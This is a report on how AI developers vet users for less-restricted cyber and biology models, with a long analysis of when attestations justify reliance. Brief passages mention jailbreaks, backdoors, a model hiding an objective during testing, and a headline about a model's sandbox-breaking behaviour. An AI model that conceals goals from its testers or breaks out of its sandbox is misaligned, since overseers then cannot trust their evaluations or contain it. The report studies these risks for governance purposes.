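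Red requires stronger verification and, with a few exceptions, is open only to businesses. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest restricted model on 5 November. To use it, a Red customer needs further approval, must pass a check of its security setup, and must send requests from approved network addresses.

After a customer is approved, its staff cannot use Daybreak until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also switch it on.

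OpenAI still monitors approved users, blocking some requests as they arrive and looking for misuse afterwards. It applies a stricter limit to accounts it considers higher risk. According to The Vanguard USA, officials described more frequent check-ins from GPT-6 Cyber to OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately.

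OpenAI's guide lists what members may not do, including reselling access or offering it to outside users, but it sets out no procedure for revoking approval or appealing a refusal. An earlier version required existing individual members to register a security key by 1 October or lose access. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

The published numbers are just as vague. OpenAI set out in April to admit "thousands" of individuals, and in November it said that "thousands" of security professionals take part. These figures do not show how fast the programme has grown or how many people OpenAI has refused or removed.

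### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners. Most were technology companies such as Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, but Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* also lists the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

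In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power and water utilities, telecoms companies and healthcare providers. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It therefore selected almost entirely by criticality, with the security requirements as a minimum test of maturity.

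*Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the US order of 12 June soon cut off ENISA's access, while Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept theirs.

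Glasswing's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic, which considers it an undercount because only some partners supplied data. It does not show how many of the flaws were fixed, and IAPS had warned that faster discovery creates opportunities for attackers when a system's operators cannot repair it. It also does not show how many of the same flaws a public model would have found.

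Cost also limited the programme's value. IAPS put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models, a serious obstacle for an organisation with a lot of code and little money. The price has since fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. The software directory TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the November model at $8 and $40, about a third as much.

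### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company was still restricting Mythos because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse in a general release. On 9 June, a week after announcing the project's expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) described it as the most powerful model Anthropic had made for wider use.

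The two decisions are easier to reconcile because Anthropic accepted an imprecise filter. Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work in general, without trying to separate honest requests from malicious ones. Detecting the subject of a request is much easier than detecting the intention behind it. Legitimate security staff lost the model's help with this work as a result, and Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for those it had vetted.

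Anthropic has narrowed the block since then. It says that from September, users of Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity, and Opus 5 if it concerns biology. This is close to Wybitul's idea of restricting answers instead of models, though he proposed many narrow categories and Anthropic uses two broad ones.

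Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. That claim matters more than the drop in blocked requests, since a weaker filter would also block less. Three outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the underlying model before release, but Help Net Security attributes the robustness claim to Anthropic alone.

Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos through Claude Security, which scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They cannot give the model instructions, and they do not have to apply for a restricted tier. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger lies in direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk.

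Anthropic needs to know less about these customers, but it still matters whether they own the code they submit. Anthropic intends Claude Security for customers' own code, but an attacker who submitted someone else's code would also receive a list of its flaws. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic establishes ownership.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let security firms pass results to clients under similar limits. In OpenAI's partner programme, a firm can build approved capabilities into a product with restricted outputs, or have its own trained staff operate the model and give clients the results. Anthropic requires separate approval for each such product or service, and does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

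### Applying to Anthropic for access

On 6 October Anthropic combined Glasswing with an older programme that had given approved users reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that existing members would move to the highest of three new tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

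| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
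| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test critical systems, and an account of what Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A testing firm applying for Red Team access can prove its standing with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers, and supplies a redacted contract, test report or client reference. This partly answers the complaint that access checks favour established institutions. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

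Organisations must also attest to their own security controls, which for Red Team Access include background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic's software enforces a few of the requirements, but it cannot enforce background checks. On Anthropic's developer platform, for example, a group of users has no Red Team Access until the administrator turns off long-lived access keys.

Some grounds for refusal have little to do with an applicant's honesty. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Sending better documents would do little to help an applicant refused on these grounds. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation for Specialized Access.

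Anthropic tested how far the tiers differ by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten exercises in planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations, each run five times under each tier's settings. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, as Help Net Security reports. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The safeguards clearly distinguish between the tiers, but Defense Access still let through 8% of the attack attempts. The test was small, Anthropic ran it itself, and it did not measure whether the right people are in each tier.

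Members have to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, unless they are exempt. By default, Anthropic's staff may review what the automatic systems flag. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this staff review, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. Anthropic's rules on ending access are more explicit than OpenAI's. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. If an organisation on the developer platform exceeds its limit on users, all its users lose access until it is back within the limit. A rejected applicant may try again after seven days, but the guide offers no appeal to anyone outside the company. The guide also gives no count of members, refusals or removals.

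### Access in biology

The biology programmes are smaller, and their criteria are less public. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers a less restricted version of its services to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with it. A biologist therefore cannot apply independently, as a security researcher can for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI considers an institution's governance and safety, including its biosafety and security controls. It concedes that its standard safeguards can considerably hinder researchers doing beneficial work, but says it puts safety first where a capability is dual-use.

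Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable. In August, its *Expanding support for scientists* stated that the Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, which left researchers in those fields with the Opus models. Anthropic was meanwhile working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. The software vendor IntuitionLabs described this programme as invitation-only in September, but by November organisations could apply, according to Help Net Security. Glasswing had also moved from invitations to applications within a few months.

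Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. The figure covers all blocked requests, so it does not show how many legitimate researchers the filter still stops. Approval in either cybersecurity or biology does not carry over to the other. For example, a hospital's security team with Red Team Access faces the same biology safeguards as anyone else. This seems right, since skill in testing networks is no evidence of skill in handling pathogens.

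### An invited group or graded verification

When Anthropic invited the first Glasswing members, it needed little evidence of who they were, since it is common knowledge that a company like Apple maintains an operating system. But Anthropic had to rely on its own judgement about whose software mattered most. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) argued that selective access was creating a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

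Anthropic also had to trust each member to choose suitable employees and protect their accounts. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled all 25 seats that Specialized Access allows, about 5,000 people would be using the models with the fewest blocks. Anthropic would know little about most of these people, although it would know their employers well. IAPS points out that such a programme is only as secure as each partner's ability to safeguard its access.

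OpenAI starts out knowing much less about many more applicants. An identity check establishes who someone is but not what they intend, so OpenAI has to trust that its remaining safeguards will stop a malicious verified user. The 2.0% completion rate under Blue supports this for requests made openly, but the evidence on disguised requests is less reassuring. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, compared with 91.5% for Astra. These figures appear to measure the models' trained refusals, the main barrier left on GPT-5.6 Sol once Blue removes the outer filters. The jailbreak test used different requests from the test behind the 2.0% figure, so the percentages cannot be combined, but a determined Blue member could probably get more out of GPT-5.6 Sol than 2.0% suggests.

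The two strategies had largely converged by December. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals, and OpenAI gives its strongest cyber model only to businesses it has approved twice. The companies still differ, mostly in how much they publish and who takes part in access decisions. Anthropic lists acceptable evidence, limits the number of users, and involves the US government in its top tier. OpenAI describes its criteria in general terms but sets out exactly which safeguards change for each model.

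IAPS's comparison of the two programmes is independent, but it relies on what the companies have made public. Neither company's guide reports how often approved members have misused their access, so outsiders cannot judge which way of choosing users leads to fewer mistakes.

A cloud host or customer that relies on one of these approvals also needs to know when the developer granted it and which model it covers. In August, Blue approval reduced refusals on OpenAI's leading general model. By late November, Blue approval alone no longer did so, but an organisation could truthfully have called itself Daybreak-approved in both months.

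## What an attestation is and what it can establish

An attestation is a statement by an identifiable party that a specified fact holds, made so that someone else can act on it. It can be a ticked box, a letter or a signed file. "Daybreak-approved" is too vague to be a useful attestation on its own. Eight parts of an attestation determine how much the recipient can do with it.

Suppose the software company wants to attack a test copy of the payroll system that a supplier runs for it. OpenAI allows this only with explicit authorisation. The supplier's security manager (the *attester*) writes that the company's team may attack (the *claim*) the test copy (the *subject*), at two network addresses and without trying to overload it (the *scope*). She has checked the supplier's list of servers (the *evidence*). Her permission starts on 1 December and expires on 14 December (the *date and expiry*).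 She writes to the company (the *intended recipient*), and the supplier agrees to pay for any damage if it was wrong about what it owns (the *consequence if false*).

An attestation must have an attester, a specific claim about some subject, and an audience that is meant to act on the claim. A statement with no evidence, expiry date or penalty can still be an attestation, but a weak one. The intended audience matters when a statement is passed on to someone else. If the company forwards the supplier's letter to OpenAI, OpenAI is relying on words written for a reader who already knew which payroll system the supplier meant.

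### Warranties, certificates and other relatives

A bare assertion, such as a reseller's advertisement that it serves only "trusted professionals", contains no fact that a reader could look up. A warranty is a contract term in which one party promises that a fact is true and owes the other something if it isn't. A business may give a warranty without checking the fact because it has priced in the risk, so a warranty determines who pays if the fact is false but doesn't necessarily show that it is true. The same sentence can be both a warranty and an attestation. OpenAI combines an organisation's application answers and attestations with its participation terms in a single "TAC Addendum". Damages might compensate OpenAI for a false answer, but they would not undo an attack.

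A certificate is a third party's attestation that a person, product or organisation met a published standard. Many recipients can use it, but it shows only that the subject passed, and the standard may not cover what they need to know. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, governs how a company manages information security, not how a model behaves. An audit report also describes what the auditor examined, the criteria used and any exceptions found. The auditor's conclusion is an attestation, and the rest of the report helps the reader judge it.

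A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It may cite many attestations as evidence, but a reader can accept all of them and still reject the argument. In hardware remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about which software is running on a machine. The recipient doesn't have to take the operator's word for this, but still has to find out whether the software is any good.

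### Facts, predictions and promises

The claims that matter most for access include statements of checkable fact, predictions and promises. A statement of checkable fact is already true or false when the attester makes it, and someone with the right records or equipment could find out which. A prediction can turn out wrong even if the attester reasoned well. Whether a promise is kept depends on what the attester later chooses to do.

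| Claim | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The applicant is the person on this passport | Checkable fact |
| Affiliation | She belongs to our testing team | Checkable fact, until she changes jobs |
| Authority to test a system | The owner has agreed to an attack on this server until Friday | Checkable fact, limited in time and target |
| Intended use | We will use the model only on our own code | Promise |
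| Account security | Everyone on the team signs in with a security key | Checkable fact about today, but a promise about next month |
| Model capability | The model cannot take over a well-defended network | Prediction, based on test results |
| Safeguard performance | The filters will stop most misuse | Prediction, based on test results |
| Isolation of an environment | The test network has no connection to the internet | Checkable fact about today, but a promise about next month |

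In May, OpenAI wrote that widening access would require knowing more reliably who its users were, which systems they were targeting, and whether they had permission. Staff records can establish who the users are, and letters of permission can establish that an owner has agreed to a test. But a team may not have chosen its targets when it applies, so it can only make promises about them.

A gatekeeper can sometimes ask an organisation to confirm a checkable fact instead of making a promise like "We will use the model internally." For example, when an organisation has Daybreak running in the wrong place and asks for a correction, OpenAI wants confirmation that the new setup does not serve customer-facing applications or third-party traffic, which an engineer could check.

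People making claims about models can easily slip from fact to prediction. It is a fact that the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attack attempts in Anthropic's test of Defense Access. The claim that they will block about nine in ten attacks by real users is a prediction, and it assumes that real attackers will behave like those in the test. Attesters can also be wrong in good faith about plain facts, as with the misconfigured router in AISI's own test network.

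### Integrity and truthfulness

An attester can strengthen a statement with a digital signature. Software computes a *hash* of the statement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and signs it with a secret key that only the attester should hold. The recipient can then confirm that the holder of the key signed this exact text. Wasi and colleagues call this property *integrity* and distinguish it from *truthfulness*, which for a test result means that the developer used a representative and unmanipulated set of tests. A signature does not establish truthfulness, because a developer can also sign results from tests it chose for being easy.

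Wasi and colleagues propose a standard "AI risk manifest", a machine-readable file that records a model's version, intended use, data, test results and known limitations. Their sample manifest, for a model that helps hospitals prioritise patients, includes a fairness score of 0.92 and a warning that nobody has validated the model for children. With a signed manifest, a hospital could confirm that no reseller had raised the score or deleted the warning, but it could not tell whether the developer had used a sound test to get the score.

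To close this gap, Wasi and colleagues want independent auditors or certified testing bodies to repeat the evaluation on the same dataset, which they can identify by its hash. Repeating the test would expose an invented or miscalculated score, but if the developer picked an easy dataset, the auditor would get the same flattering result. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring developers to explain their choice of metric and letting outsiders spot-check the live model. Someone must still judge whether the tests resemble the customer's use, so Wasi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that customers would no longer have to trust the developer's claims directly, only the integrity of the verification chain. The manifest's main metrics (bias, energy use and the origins of data) are also the wrong ones for a gatekeeper deciding on cyber access.

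In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a narrower use for signatures. They would tie each claim about how a developer trained and released a model to the hash of the exact model file. A supplier could not then present a good report on one model as a report on another, because the hashes would not match. If a model arrived without enough evidence, the recipient's software would quarantine it until someone had reviewed it. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. A recipient can therefore have the right file and accurate training records without knowing how the model will behave.

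This method also requires the recipient to have the file. A customer of a hosted model cannot compute its hash and, without remote attestation, has to trust the host about which version they are using.

### The single sign-on attestation

OpenAI announced in spring 2026 that from 1 June, individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber would have to turn on Advanced Account Security to use its most capable and permissive models. An organisation could instead attest that its single sign-on used phishing-resistant authentication. With single sign-on, employees log in to their employer's system, which then confirms their identity to OpenAI. A login method resists phishing if a fake login page cannot capture anything an attacker could reuse. Passkeys and security keys prevent this by responding only to the genuine site.

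For members who enrolled individually, OpenAI enforced the protections itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), the setting disables password login and account recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions, and alerts users to new logins. But it is available only for personal accounts, not those that an enterprise manages (OpenAI, *Advanced Account Security*). Many organisations therefore could not have enrolled their staff.

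OpenAI learns from the attestation that a particular organisation claims to have a phishing-resistant login method, and it gains someone to hold responsible. OpenAI requires accurate answers on the application form and warns that inaccurate ones may delay or prevent approval.

OpenAI does not learn whether every employee uses the method. An organisation that issues security keys but also accepts codes by text message could truthfully say that phishing-resistant authentication is part of its workflow. The attestation also doesn't cover account recovery, so if the help desk restores access after a phone call, an attacker could try to get in that way. Nor does it cover every account with a company email address, because OpenAI sends only members of the organisation's workspace through single sign-on, and colleagues outside it still log in with a password or a social media account. OpenAI mentions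 no supporting evidence in its announcements of the option, and the person who fills in the form may not run the login system.

The announcements give no expiry date. The statement would become false if the organisation switched to a login system without phishing-resistant methods, and misleading if an administrator brought back text-message codes for people who had lost their keys. The same would happen if the organisation bought another company and added its staff, who still used passwords, to the workspace.

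The statement can also become outdated while remaining true. In April, OpenAI accepted passkeys stored in software from individual members. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported a stricter rule, due to start in September. By November, an individual needed a physical key with a passkey that could not be copied, and OpenAI checked signed information from the key about its model. An organisation whose staff used software passkeys could have truthfully repeated its original statement, even though it no longer matched what OpenAI required of individuals.

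An individual can lose access if their account no longer has a qualifying key, but OpenAI may not know that an employer's login system has changed unless someone tells it. Direct checks can also fail. OpenAI had to remove some individual members' access and ask them to reapply after it found a technical error in its own verification process.

In its November guide for organisations, OpenAI tells Daybreak Red customers to enable and enforce single sign-on but does not list the attestation. Enforcing single sign-on ensures that staff use their employer's login, but not that the login resists phishing.

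### Hard cases for the definition

A system card has an identifiable author but no particular addressee. Its specific test results still count as attestations, because the developer publishes them for customers and regulators to act on, and an intended recipient can be a group. An internal memo with the same figures would not count, although its author might have been more candid. The definition therefore covers statements offered for others to use, which are not always the ones most likely to be true. A system card also gives a customer less assurance than a letter would, because the developer may have tested the model with different settings and may owe the reader nothing if a figure is wrong. A customer can get more assurance by asking the developer to confirm in writing that the results apply to the version and settings the customer will receive.

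An attestation about an earlier model version can remain true, but it applies only to that version. AISI's April figure for Claude Mythos Preview was still accurate for the earlier checkpoint in May, when a newer one did better on the same simulated network. Anyone who applied the April figure to the newer checkpoint would be adding their own claim that nothing relevant had changed.

Rules can change in the same way. In June, OpenAI told organisations to keep trusted access in an organisation account or workspace reserved for internal security work. By November, it also allowed internal-only projects within an account that serves customers. A company that says it "meets OpenAI's isolation rules" could therefore mean different arrangements in June and November, so its attestation should describe the actual arrangement.

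An attestation must specify a fact, so a statement hedged until nothing could contradict it does not qualify. A gatekeeper can test a statement by asking what evidence would show it to be false. In May, OpenAI described its first cyber-permissive models as "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability" beyond GPT-5.5. A far higher score for GPT-5.5-Cyber than for GPT-5.5 would not have contradicted that statement, because it describes only an intention. Both models' scores on a named test would be more useful to a gatekeeper. But some hedges make a statement more useful. "We reviewed every flagged request from June to August and found no misuse" claims much less than "nobody misuses our access", but the records of the review could show it to be false.

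## When relying on an attestation is reasonable

A gatekeeper that acts on an attestation takes the risk that it is false. The usual argument for taking that risk has four premises: the attester knows more about the fact than the gatekeeper does, the attester has reason to tell the truth, checking again would not be worth the effort, and someone will be held responsible for any error.

Suppose the software company hires a contractor for three months and wants her to use a developer's restricted cyber model. The company's security manager writes to the developer that the contractor will test only the company's own products, and that he knows of no misconduct in her earlier work. He has interviewed her and phoned two former clients, and he will see her assignments every week. The company would lose its own access if the developer caught it lying. The developer could repeat the phone calls,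 but it has thousands of other applicants. All four premises seem to hold, so accepting the letter looks sensible.

### Where the argument can fail

An attester can know more than the gatekeeper but still not know enough. The manager knows the contractor's assignments well but can only guess at her intentions. Developers face a similar problem with their models. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from the results to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. A developer's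 claim about its safeguards is fragile if the developer never tested them in a setting like the customer's, for example with the customer's own attack tools connected to the model.

The attester can meet this objection by attesting only to checkable facts, such as test results or the contractor's assignments. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to set limits on its bias.

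Attesters also have reasons to be less than fully truthful. The company wants the contractor to start work, and the developer wants to sell access. Competition makes this worse, since a developer that spends another month testing its safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient", in which the rush to deploy, rivalry between countries, and the convenience of simple tests all favour quick evidence over deeper evidence. They present this as a reason to expect the problem to persist, but don't claim to have proved the cause. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against letting companies assess themselves. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information, so having an outsider write the report does not remove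 the developer's interest in the result.

But an attester with an interest in the answer may still tell the truth. Most businesses expect to deal with each other again, and a company that lies about a contractor risks losing access for its whole team. How much this deters lying depends on how likely the lie is to be discovered. If the company claimed to employ someone it had never hired, its payroll records would expose the lie in any dispute. A developer that exaggerated how well its filters stop disguised attacks might never be found out. An interested attester is therefore more credible when others can later check its claims. It is also more credible when it admits something that damages its own case, such as an employee's past misuse.

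Checking is too expensive for some facts but not for others. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an established identity check at under $2 per user, so a developer has little excuse for taking an applicant's name on trust. Phoning a contractor's former clients takes hours, and the customer of a hosted model may be unable to repeat the developer's tests however much it spends. A gatekeeper can reduce the work by checking a random sample. If it investigates one letter in twenty, it learns roughly how often such letters are wrong, and no attester can be sure that its own letter will go unchecked. Sampling does little to stop a single catastrophic user, though, because that user's letter will probably not be in the sample. The value of a check also depends on the harm it might prevent, so an expensive check can be worthwhile for a model that could disable a hospital even if it would be wasteful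 for a less dangerous one.

A promise to answer for errors offers the least protection when the danger is greatest. Farnsworth observes in *The Economic Loss Rule* that money repairs financial losses more easily than physical ones. Compensation can return someone who lost an investment close to where they started, but it can't do the same for someone who lost a limb. If the contractor shut down a hospital's systems, the software company might be unable to pay for the damage, and payment would not help a patient who had died.

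Liability can still encourage checking before anything goes wrong, because a manager who knows that his employer will pay for a false attestation letter has reason to make phone calls to verify its claims. The developer can also penalize a false attestation by cutting off access, without going to court. These penalties can deter a company with customers and a reputation, but not a fraudster who set up a company intending to abandon it. Recourse therefore supports relying on an attestation only when the attester has something to lose.

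### Trust by default and trust with reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs any of this supporting evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, non-reductionists hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. Reductionists hold that we also need positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony.

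Ordinary life seems to favour the non-reductionists. A traveller asks a stranger the way to her hotel and believes the answer, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Some critics of reductionism add that people are bad at spotting false testimony, so if we needed positive reasons to trust a speaker, we would be entitled to believe much less than we do. Other researchers dispute the evidence that people are bad at this. The main objection to non-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. A reader of an anonymous blog may have no particular reason to doubt it, but it would be irresponsible to believe whatever it contained.

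A gatekeeper's position is much more like the blog reader's. The stranger in the street gains nothing by misdirecting the traveller, who loses only a few minutes if the directions are wrong. But an applicant for a restricted model gains access by saying the right thing, and a competent fraudster will have removed every obvious sign of fraud. The absence of warning signs is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the gatekeeper should also want positive reasons to believe the applicant.

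The reductionists' demand for reasons that do not rest on more testimony is also useful in practice, although a gatekeeper can rarely meet it in full. If the developer trusts the contractor because of the manager, the manager because of the company's application form, and the form because of a reference from another customer, it has four statements and no observations of its own. Even one observation can help a lot, such as a comparison of the company's last 50 attestations with what the developer later learned about them.

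In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks what evidence about a speaker should change our trust, leaving the general dispute aside. He imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and finds the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The speaker may be honest and have excellent eyesight, but he had no opportunity to see the cars. Goldman also considers a speaker's ability and sincerity. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and can see well.

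A gatekeeper that cannot judge a claim directly can still check whether the attester was in a position to know. If the contractor came through an agency and the manager vouching for her has never met her, the developer can discover this with one question. The attester's ability is harder to judge. Someone who knows little about security testing may not know which certificates are difficult to earn, so a gatekeeper needs some expertise just to choose whom to believe.

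### Justifiable reliance in tort law

When someone sues over a false statement, courts have to decide how much trust in it was acceptable. Many US courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under section 552, people who carelessly supply false information in the course of business, to guide others in their business dealings, are liable for financial losses those others suffer through "justifiable reliance" on it.

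Under the section, a person can sue only if the supplier intended to guide them or a limited group that includes them, or knew that the recipient would pass the information on to them. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind, or one much like it. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an accountant knows in a general way that companies show their audited accounts to lenders, but nobody has told him of any intended use. He is not liable to a bank that lends money relying on his careless audit. Farnsworth, who led the drafting of a newer Restatement on economic harm, describes a similar rule, under which a defendant may be liable if it acted to give the plaintiff something to rely on. A cloud host that acts on a letter addressed only to the developer might therefore have no claim if the letter is wrong, so it would be safer for the host to ask for a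 letter addressed to itself.

In *Field v. Mans* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much the recipient has to check. William and Norinne Field sold land to a company that Philip Mans controlled, and kept the right to demand full payment if the company transferred the land without their consent. The company transferred it without their consent, and the next day Mans wrote to ask the Fields to waive this right, without mentioning the transfer. A lower court ruled against the Fields because they had not looked for a transfer after this exchange, as it held a reasonable person would have.

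The U.S. Supreme Court held that this standard was too demanding. A victim of fraud needed to show only justifiable reliance, which depends on what that victim knew and could understand. The victim has to investigate only if a cursory glance would have revealed the falsehood or if there was already a warning sign. Of the 46 states that had taken a position by 1978, 36 used such an intermediate standard, five required reasonable reliance, and five required only that the victim had actually relied on the statement.

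The lenient standard makes sense in a dispute between a liar and the person he deceived, since the liar has little claim to sympathy. A gatekeeper should hold itself to a higher standard, because if it admits a malicious user, most of the harm falls on people who never saw the attestation. The rule about warnings applies more directly to gatekeepers. If the developer hears that the contractor has been offering her services to other firms, it can no longer rely on the manager's letter and has to make its own inquiries.

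The California Supreme Court's *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.* (1997) concerned harm to a third party. Officials at three school districts that had employed an administrator wrote him glowing references, although they allegedly knew of complaints about his sexual misconduct with students. One recommended him "without reservation". Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old student there said he had assaulted her. She sued the officials and their districts, although she had never seen the letters.

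The California Supreme Court had to assume that her allegations were true, because the case had not gone to trial. It ruled that she could sue for fraud or negligent misrepresentation. A former employer ordinarily has no duty to tell outsiders bad news about someone. But the court treated unqualified praise from people who knew of the complaints as a misleading half-truth that created a foreseeable and substantial risk of physical harm. It drew on sections 310 and 311 of the Restatement, which can protect third parties as well as the person who received the false information.

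The case shows that a reference can mislead by omission. The manager's letter could accurately praise the contractor's skill but omit that a client had dismissed her for copying its data. The developer should ask him directly whether he knows of any complaint, because a false answer is easier to prove than a misleading omission. The case also shows a gap in liability. Sections 310 and 311 concern physical harm, and section 552 covers financial loss only for a limited group, so a stranger who lost money in a cyber attack might not be covered.

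### Conditions for reasonable reliance

Each way the argument can fail suggests something to ask before relying on an attestation. The table applies these conditions to the manager's letter.

| Condition | What the developer should ask |
|---|---|
| Competence | Could the manager observe what he describes, and does he have the skill to judge it? |
| Independence | What do he and his employer gain if the developer approves her? |
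| Specificity | Does the letter name the contractor, her task and the systems she will test? |
| Currency | When did he check, and what change would make the letter out of date? |
| Checkability | Can the developer confirm any of it from a source the company does not control? |
| Recourse | What will the company lose if the letter is false? |
| No warning signs | Does anything the developer knows conflict with the letter? |
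| A standard that rises with the stakes | How much harm could she do with this access? |

A letter can be weak on one condition and still deserve some trust. This one fails on independence, because the manager works for the company that wants the access. The developer can partly make up for that by phoning a former client at a number it found itself. Hiring an outside body to vouch for the contractor would help less if the company chose and paid that body. For auditors of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the industry, and terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor.

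Other safeguards cannot as easily make up for an attestation that is vague or out of date. If the manager's letter does not identify the systems, no penalty or outside check can establish that the contractor is authorized to attack a particular one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to include their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The letter could likewise expire when the contract ends or the contractor moves to another project, whichever comes first.

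An unexplained warning sign should stop the process, even if the letter is otherwise strong, because an impostor would choose to imitate an attester with an excellent record.

### How sure a gatekeeper needs to be

A simple calculation shows how the required standard rises with the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is malicious, *B* the benefit of admitting an honest one, and *H* the harm of admitting a malicious one. Admitting the applicant gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *H* with probability *p*. It is worthwhile on average if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which means that

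*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the gatekeeper should admit applicants whose chance of being malicious is below 1%.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them are malicious, and 99% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones pass the gatekeeper's check. On average, about 9,890 honest applicants and 0.5 malicious ones pass, so an approved user has about a 0.005% chance of being malicious.

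If *H* is 100,000 times *B*, however, the threshold is about 0.001%, and the expected share of malicious users among those approved is about five times as high. The honest users bring a benefit of 9,890*B*, but the expected harm is about 50,000*B*. The gatekeeper would do better to admit nobody, even though the check stops 95% of malicious applicants.

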